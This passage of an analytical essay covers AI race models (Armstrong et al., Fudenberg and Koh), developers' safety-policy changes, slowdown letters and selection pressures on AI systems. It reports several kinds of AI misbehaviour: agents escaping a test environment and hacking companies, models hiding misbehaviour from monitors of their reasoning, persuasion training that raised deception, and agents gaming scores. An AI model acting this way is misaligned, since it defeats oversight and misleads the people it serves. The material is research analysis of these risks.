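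The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues comes closest to testing claim (d), that competition pursues its direction as an agent would. Someone who guesses at random gives each owner a 50% chance of disconnecting and so scores −0.69 per owner. Someone who assumes that the lake as a whole is aiming at pollution predicts every disconnection and scores zero, an improvement of 0.69. But someone who assumes that each owner wants more money would make the same predictions. This always happens in a potential game, because each move changes the potential by the same amount as it changes the moving player's payoff.

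The two assumptions lead to different predictions when the rules change. When the government introduces a $300 charge, the owners of every farm install filters, as we would predict if we assumed that they want money. If we assumed instead that the lake is aiming at pollution, we would wrongly predict that it finds some way to stay polluted.

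## The race among AI developers: models and record

People who write about Moloch and AI usually have the race among AI developers in mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Economists have built several models of the race, and not all of them are prisoner's dilemmas. Which kind of model fits affects whether inspections alone could end the race.

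### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a model that many later papers refer to. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

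The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, *μ* is 2, enmity is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all five choose a safety level of 0.4, each has a one in five chance of winning. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth 0.4 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.002. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the fifth of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. These effects cancel, so no team wants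 to change its level, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the teams settle at *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that is 1 or more.

The same five teams would not stay at complete safety. If four of them did, the fifth would do best at a safety level of about 0.7. If everyone moved to 0.7, the best reply would be 0.55, then about 0.48, and so on down to 0.4. With all five at complete safety, each team would expect 0.2 points, but with all five at 0.4, each expects only 0.08. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a range of choices instead of two. With only two teams, the formula gives 1, so neither team would gain by cutting its precautions and there is no dilemma.

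The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. They were surprised to find that it also rises when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level is only 0.3.

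Extra teams can also reduce the risk. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once and never see how the others respond. It assumes that a disaster is equally bad for all of them, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The paper adds that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because coming first isn't such a large advantage. The model represents this preference as low enmity. Enmity is one of the few things in the model that people could change, for instance by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

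### Speed and safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

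When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm would lose 80 whether or not it took part. If two equal firms race, each expects 0.7 × 100 ÷ 2 − 0.3 × 80, or 11. With four firms, each expects −6.5, so all of them would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −24, and one that continues alone after the others drop out expects 46. Racing is the better choice in both cases, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dziuda uses similar reasoning in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, writing that firms will suffer from a catastrophe anyway and "may as well participate".

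Competition does not always make matters worse in this model. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can benefit all of them. In the two-move prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a commitment to cooperate gives the other player no reason to do the same. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because the firms can put more into both speed and safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in such a market. A cautious government project could also help by giving private firms a reason to be more careful.

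The finding that more firms increase the danger depends on the model. Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier modelled a contest in which two competitors are enough to create the danger and additional ones reduce recklessness. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are equilibria. A government that merged five developers into three would reduce the risk in some of these models and might raise it in others.

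### When rivals can see each other

Real developers can change their speed when a rival changes its own, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

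Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety research (called pacing in the model), their profits grow by 5%. If only one firm slows to this pace, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on how that rate compares with these figures.

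| Yearly disaster rate | What the firms can settle on | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | No dilemma for the firms, which both earn more by racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | An assurance game |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens | The leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does |

None of the rows is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond. In the middle row, each firm can promise to pace until the other starts racing and then to race forever, so neither gains by racing first. The first row may be the worst for everyone else. These firms accept a 4% yearly chance of disaster because they count only their own lost profits.

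Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new models until they deploy them. With a disaster rate of 6% and future profits discounted at 30% a year, pacing now lasts only if the delay before deployment is less than about ten months. With a longer delay, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by racing in secret although both would rather pace than race. At a disaster rate of 9%, pacing would last with a delay of up to about six years. Their model assumes that hidden AI is harmless until deployment, which seems too optimistic. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

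Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, where teams use it only to judge how close their competitors are. It makes the race less dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms also use it to catch each other cheating. Telling competitors exactly how advanced each developer's models are might add to the pressure. Confirming that all developers are keeping to an agreed pace should reduce it, and an inspector could do this without revealing exactly how advanced their models are.

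Shared danger slows the race in some models but not in others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", where competitors build AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The catastrophe would hit a firm whether it led or followed, so the danger doesn't affect when the firm chooses to move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's speed determines how much danger both firms face, so the leader has a reason to slow down. The models differ mainly in whether one developer's restraint would reduce the danger or only change who causes it.

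Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three developers. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule shared by all three on how much of their computing power goes into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one developer followed the rule, its rivals would slow down, but less than under the shared rule. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to 54%.

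Gan acknowledges that these numbers illustrate a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and then sets the contest to the strength that produces this share. Impatience and the harm developers ignore explain less than a tenth of the incentive to go that fast, and the contest accounts for the rest by construction. So the model can show how large the effect of a contest would be if the scenario were right, but it can't show that a contest is why real developers race.

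Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late, keep some results to themselves and worry about foreign rivals. But the result shows that preventing anyone from winning the prize can work as well as limiting speed.

### What developers have done under pressure

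Some developers state in their safety policies that their precautions depend on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. Under a new clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

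This resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, in which each team lowers its precautions because the others have. The last promise should stop OpenAI from taking fewer precautions than the most careless developer, but OpenAI could still move most of the way to that developer's level. A conditional policy can also support cooperation, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stay slow because each knows that the other will speed up if it does. OpenAI's clause could work that way only if rivals cared about how OpenAI would respond.

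Anthropic had written a similar exception into its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models so that it no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that run them. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that pressure to launch the model influenced the change.

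Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the promise in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promised to publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it both led the race and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

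The reasons given for this change are those of the prisoner's dilemma. As far as is publicly known, though, Anthropic had never paused training under the old promise, so keeping the promise had not lost it any customers. It acted on what it expected to happen, as Delaware did when it changed its company law. The remaining promise to delay is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the leader waits while the follower catches up. That promise matters more if Anthropic is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology critic Dave Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

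Journalists have also reported cuts in testing time. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This could be true, since a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones. But one tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

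Developers have sometimes held back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit hidden security flaws, but did not release it to the public at the time. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a July break-in had forced the company to pause training. Neither company lost its place among the leaders. These examples count against the idea that any delay is fatal, though they don't show how much a developer would lose from a long pause.

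Competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains how he thinks his "race to the top" works. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers have something like the influence of California's car buyers, because developers compete for them and can't easily replace them.

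Zvi Mowshowitz likes this but sees two problems with it. Recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. More importantly, Anthropic also has to race on capabilities if it wants to lead, which pushes others to go faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that running both races is not worth it if even the best developer's safety standards are inadequate, and he thinks they are.

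### Attempts to slow down together

In 2026 many people inside the companies said publicly that they wanted a way out of the race. The July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the tools to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, as did Amodei, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

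Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed the letter. These are rough estimates based on a search of the letter's website and staff numbers from LinkedIn. They also understate support among senior people, who signed at a much higher rate. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter.

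John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge helps in an assurance game but would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

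Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilization, and that engineers who disagreed this way about a bridge would close it at once. He also doubted that better security and oversight could contain self-improving AI. Mowshowitz shared some of his concerns but thought many of the letter's signatories would not have signed a more strongly worded version.

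In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's July break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He thought that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
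2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thought the second step would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support.

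On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it contains no penalties or limits on speed, so each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. But audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work. They might also give developers experience with outside checks, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

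In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and govern the pace of development more generally. He still opposed a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the same month, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. No binding agreement that year limited the speed of AI development.

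### Who would profit from a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would use the rules for their own benefit. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow had made a fuller argument in September, in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He argued that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a developer that spends a fortune on a better model loses its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one, and has to start spending again.

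Doctorow argues that the companies' only escape is to agree to stop competing. But antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and the agreement would leave the market to Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run and which are only about four months behind. If the government decided that superintelligence threatened human survival, it could exempt the companies from antitrust law and ban the open-weight models. Doctorow points out that large technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly promising not to recruit each other's engineers.

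This argument and the economists' models describe much the same trap but differ on who benefits when it ends. A slowdown could protect the public from a dangerous technology while also, like a cartel, protecting the companies from competition with each other. In the University of Chicago's account of his model, Bueno de Mesquita says that a firm may support rules for the whole industry because they relieve it of pressure to neglect safety. Its support therefore need not be public-spirited or deceptive.

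Anthropic has denied part of the charge. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", although it called for a crackdown on companies that copy models' abilities on an industrial scale. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants developers to stay liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. But such statements are easy to make, and the details of any law would matter more.

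Doctorow is least convincing when he dismisses the danger, describing a language model as a "word-guessing program" that nobody should fear. Agents built on such models broke out of a test and attacked other companies, so the danger can't be only a sales pitch. His warning about market power would still apply. Rules could limit the speed of the riskiest research while leaving developers free to compete on price, and could exempt smaller open-weight models that pose little risk. If the companies opposed such rules and insisted on an antitrust exemption, Doctorow's explanation would be much more plausible.

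In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks Amodei can't be trusted to stop it. He notes that Amodei had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares despite his worries. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only report violations is in a much weaker position.

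### Which game the developers are in

Executives could sign the same letter supporting a slowdown whether they were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so public support does not show which game developers are playing. The best evidence would be how developers behave when they can see that their rivals are holding back, but there has not yet been a large, verified slowdown.

Developers' beliefs about the danger also matter. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, has sliders for readers' own estimates of the chance of doom and other quantities. Developers' estimates differ too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that thinks the risk is low enough prefers racing even if everyone else would slow down with it. Such a firm is in neither game, and the people who lose are mostly outside the industry.

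A government's decision to race also depends on what it expects winning to bring. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the view that the United States should race, including that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that a rival such as China is racing or soon will be. Losing is much less frightening if the first assumption is false, and there is no urgent need to race if the second is. A government that wrongly believes both could prompt a rival to start racing.

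The leading American developers are probably in a prisoner's dilemma now, mainly because they can't see each other's unreleased models and nobody can punish them for speeding up. But if their leaders believe what they say about the danger, reliable inspection could turn it into an assurance game. That makes Amodei's embedded evaluators a sensible first step. They won't be enough for a developer that privately thinks the danger is small, because it wouldn't want to slow down even if the inspectors proved that everyone else had. A government would need the penalties Karpf has in mind to restrain that developer.

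## Competition acting on AI systems themselves

Competition might change AI systems in ways that no developer intends. Customers and rivals affect which systems spread and what companies train them to do, so an industry could end up with deceptive systems even if every developer wanted honest ones. How likely this is depends on who selects the systems and what they can see.

### Natural selection and breeding

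In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks thinks AI meets the three basic conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in how well systems spread.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Hendrycks expects it to do better in general, so other companies will copy it or lose business. AI generations might take only minutes, so this shift could happen quickly.

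*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, regardless of motive. A system that helps engineers build a more capable successor counts as selfish if the successor is harder to understand. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since it covers tools that people adopt simply because they work well.

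Having more options is also not always an advantage. A bank that is liable for its agent's crimes would prefer an agent that never breaks the law to one that is willing to break it, provided the bank can tell them apart.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding also meets Hendrycks's three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds are gentle. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and bred for aggression. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks's argument requires blind selection, and that AI development isn't blind, because people decide which systems to build and release.

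One objection is that an intelligent system could work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. However, breeders can produce deception by accident if they reward whatever passes a test. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to conceal it.

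Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources. A 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher similarly distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. According to its abstract on The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating and deception, even in very simple digital organisms.

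Something close to a feral episode has already happened. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) notes that official reports do not suggest the agents made full copies of themselves, but thinks it plausible that ideas spread among them, with agents that had found a way in persuading others to join. This would be selection among ideas with no breeder controlling it.

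### Helpfulness as insurance

Even without breeders, selection can favour systems that help people. In Lo and Zhao's model, each family of AI systems shares software and computers, so one failure can hit the whole family at once. People then decide which systems to restore.

Suppose nine rounds in ten are normal. In a normal round, a self-directed system, which spends everything on copying itself, leaves 1.2 successors on average, and a helpful one, which spends some of its resources on helping people, leaves 1. In the other rounds, a shared failure strikes, and self-directed systems leave only 0.1 successors each, while helpful ones leave 0.8 because people restore them. In the long run, a family of purely self-directed systems shrinks by about 6% a round, and a family of purely helpful ones shrinks by about 2%. A family in which 47% of the systems are helpful grows by 0.6%.

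If people restored both kinds equally, the helpful systems would get nothing in return for copying themselves more slowly, and the family would do best without them. The helpful systems would also lose their advantage if AI systems learned to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao add that checking which systems deserve help is a public good, so too few people may do it. Their model supports Boudry and Friederich's view of breeding but suggests that the benefits of breeding may not last.

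### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether markets could select machines the way a breeder would. In their model, each firm owns a machine whose software divides its output between consumer goods and new machines. Small errors in the software occasionally produce a machine that makes too many copies of itself.

If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for such machines, firms use fewer of them, and the machines disappear. But if buyers have to judge machines by their performance, and performance is even slightly noisy, the efficient outcome is unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

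This result occurs because small deviations are hard to tell from ordinary variation. As a deviation gets smaller, the penalty from lower prices shrinks much faster than the advantage from extra copying. Suppose a machine that diverts a fraction *d* of its output spreads faster by *d*, but lower prices slow it by 20*d*². A machine that diverts 10% gains 10% and loses 20%, so it dies out. A machine that diverts 1% gains 1% and loses only 0.2%, so it spreads. Once all machines divert 1%, one that diverts another 1% can spread in the same way.

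With an advantage of 0.8% per generation, such machines would take about 580 generations to go from 1% of the total to half. The result describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. People would probably notice that there was less and less to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also suggests that rising costs could limit the copying, that owners could use better contracts, and that some machines might grow at the expense of other machines instead of people.

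### Farms that police each other

Chassang considers a world in which people no longer control AI systems, and asks whether the systems could restrain each other. In a simulation, a language model runs each of 100 farms. Half grow barley, half grow hops, and a farm must trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms close, and the farms that invested the most are the most likely to acquire the replacements. Each farm follows a short written constitution, which the language model revises after every round. A farm's replacements inherit its constitution.

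All the farms in a run began with the same constitution. Every version required them to give at least half of their beer to people. The second version also barred them from trading with farms that did not share, and the third extended the ban to farms that were not selective about their own trading partners. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 rounds for each version.

| | Share only | Share and refuse non-sharers | Also refuse unselective farms |
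|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer that went to people | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% |
| Units of beer that went to people | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 |
| Units of beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 |
| Successful trades | 99% | 92% | 76% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms helped, but the strictest rule prevented so much trade that people got hardly any more beer than under the second rule. The benefit didn't last, and in the last 20 rounds people received about 6% of the beer under each of the three rules.

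A simpler model helps explain the collapse. Suppose strict farms give away half of their beer and trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only among themselves. If a third of all farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner a third of the time and keeps all its beer. A strict farm finds one two-thirds of the time and keeps half, so both kinds expand equally fast. If more than a third are selfish, the strict farms die out. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting mix, but here a wider range of starting mixes leads to an entirely selfish population. If farms occasionally switch type at random, Chassang's formula implies that a population of ten farms will be entirely strict only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

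Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" farm that only shares its beer and excludes others when its own type has a large majority. This constitution kept the farms sharing more, and for longer, than the alternatives did. But people get little or nothing from pragmatic farms when those farms are outnumbered, which is when people would need the beer most.

Selection may not explain all the drift in these runs. The language model rewrote the constitutions every round to improve productivity, and this repeated rewriting alone could have gradually removed a promise to share.

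### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the computer scientists Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronics on Amazon, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

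For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 members of the public with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it to produce messages like the one most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the audience's comments.

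The trained models then competed against the original versions on new items, and a separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other problems. The table shows the results for text feedback. The false messages misrepresent the product in the sales task and spread disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False messages before training | False messages after training |
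|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media increased too. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

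El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model.

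Some of the increases are also small. GPT-4o checked Llama's sales pitches three times. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% afterwards, so most of the rise comes from one low reading before training. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 and hardly varied between checks.

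When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou accept that the strength of the effect depends on the audience.

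Real people also compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the persuasion works on people, but it doesn't show how they would react to learning that a claim was false.

A more basic limitation is that the design tests training on approval, not competition between sellers. Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, and no company lost customers to another. A monopolist that trained its sales agent on customers' reactions might get the same result. Competition matters if it gives companies a stronger reason to train this way, which is plausible but a separate claim. Because El and Zou compare the trained models with the originals, some of the change could also come from fine-tuning of any kind. Training another copy on messages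 picked at random would help separate that effect from the effect of training on approval.

The simulated customers also never receive the watch case. A real buyer who expected silicone could return it, write a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims. Their experiment therefore fits shopping less well than it fits much of social media and politics, where people judge a message and never learn whether it was true.

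### When rivals' biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can help even if no AI provider shares the user's goals. In its example, a doctor consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each system's goals include the patient's health but also getting the doctor to prescribe its maker's drug.

Suppose two companies each sell a drug, and each values the patient's benefit plus 3 points if the doctor chooses its own drug. The average of the two companies' values is the patient's benefit plus 1.5, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The biases cancel, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

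This is the key condition. The user's goals must lie close to the "convex hull" of the providers' goals, which here means that some weighted sum of the providers' values, with no negative weights, matches the user's values up to a constant:

*u* ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, each *U* is its value to one provider, the *w*s are the weights and *c* is the constant. The match must hold for every choice the user could make and every state of the world.

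If the doctor is about to choose the worse drug, switching to the better one would raise *u* and therefore the weighted sum. At least one company must gain from the switch, so it has a reason to tell the doctor the truth. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best choice, the user also makes that choice in every equilibrium among misaligned systems. A similar guarantee holds if the user tests all the systems and picks the best one.

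The condition fails if the providers share a bias. If the patient would do best with no drug, each company still gains 3 points from selling its drug and nothing if the doctor prescribes nothing. No weighting of the companies' payoffs removes this shared bias, and both may have no reason to recommend going without a drug. Similarly, AI developers that all profit from keeping people online longer would not correct each other.

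Collina and colleagues tested how often such a combination exists. In one experiment, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated this with up to 100 reworded versions of its instructions. A weighted combination of the reworded versions came much closer to the original judgments than any single version. They found the same with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. But rewording instructions probably produces fairly random errors, unlike the biases from a common business model.

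The user in their main model also knows how each system will behave in conversation, whereas El and Zou's audience saw only the messages. That difference probably matters more than the number of competitors, because a seller gains nothing from habitual exaggeration that buyers fully understand.

### Prices and shared risk

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers AI agents whose goals are already fixed. Each firm gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent's goals include both the firm's profit and a score that the owner does not value, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the real problem. The agent can divert capacity from useful work to raise this score.

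Prices limit how much capacity an AI agent diverts from useful work. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. In Pinter's numerical example, halving the useful capacity cuts output by 13% but raises the value of the last useful unit by 74%. An agent that cares about profit then has a stronger reason to divert less.

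Shared risk weakens this discipline. In the model, diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys much of the economy's output, as when one firm's agents attack another's systems. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. An agent that expects more diversion from others expects to gain less from useful work, so it diverts more.

With a disaster that destroys 99% of output, Pinter's example has three equilibria.

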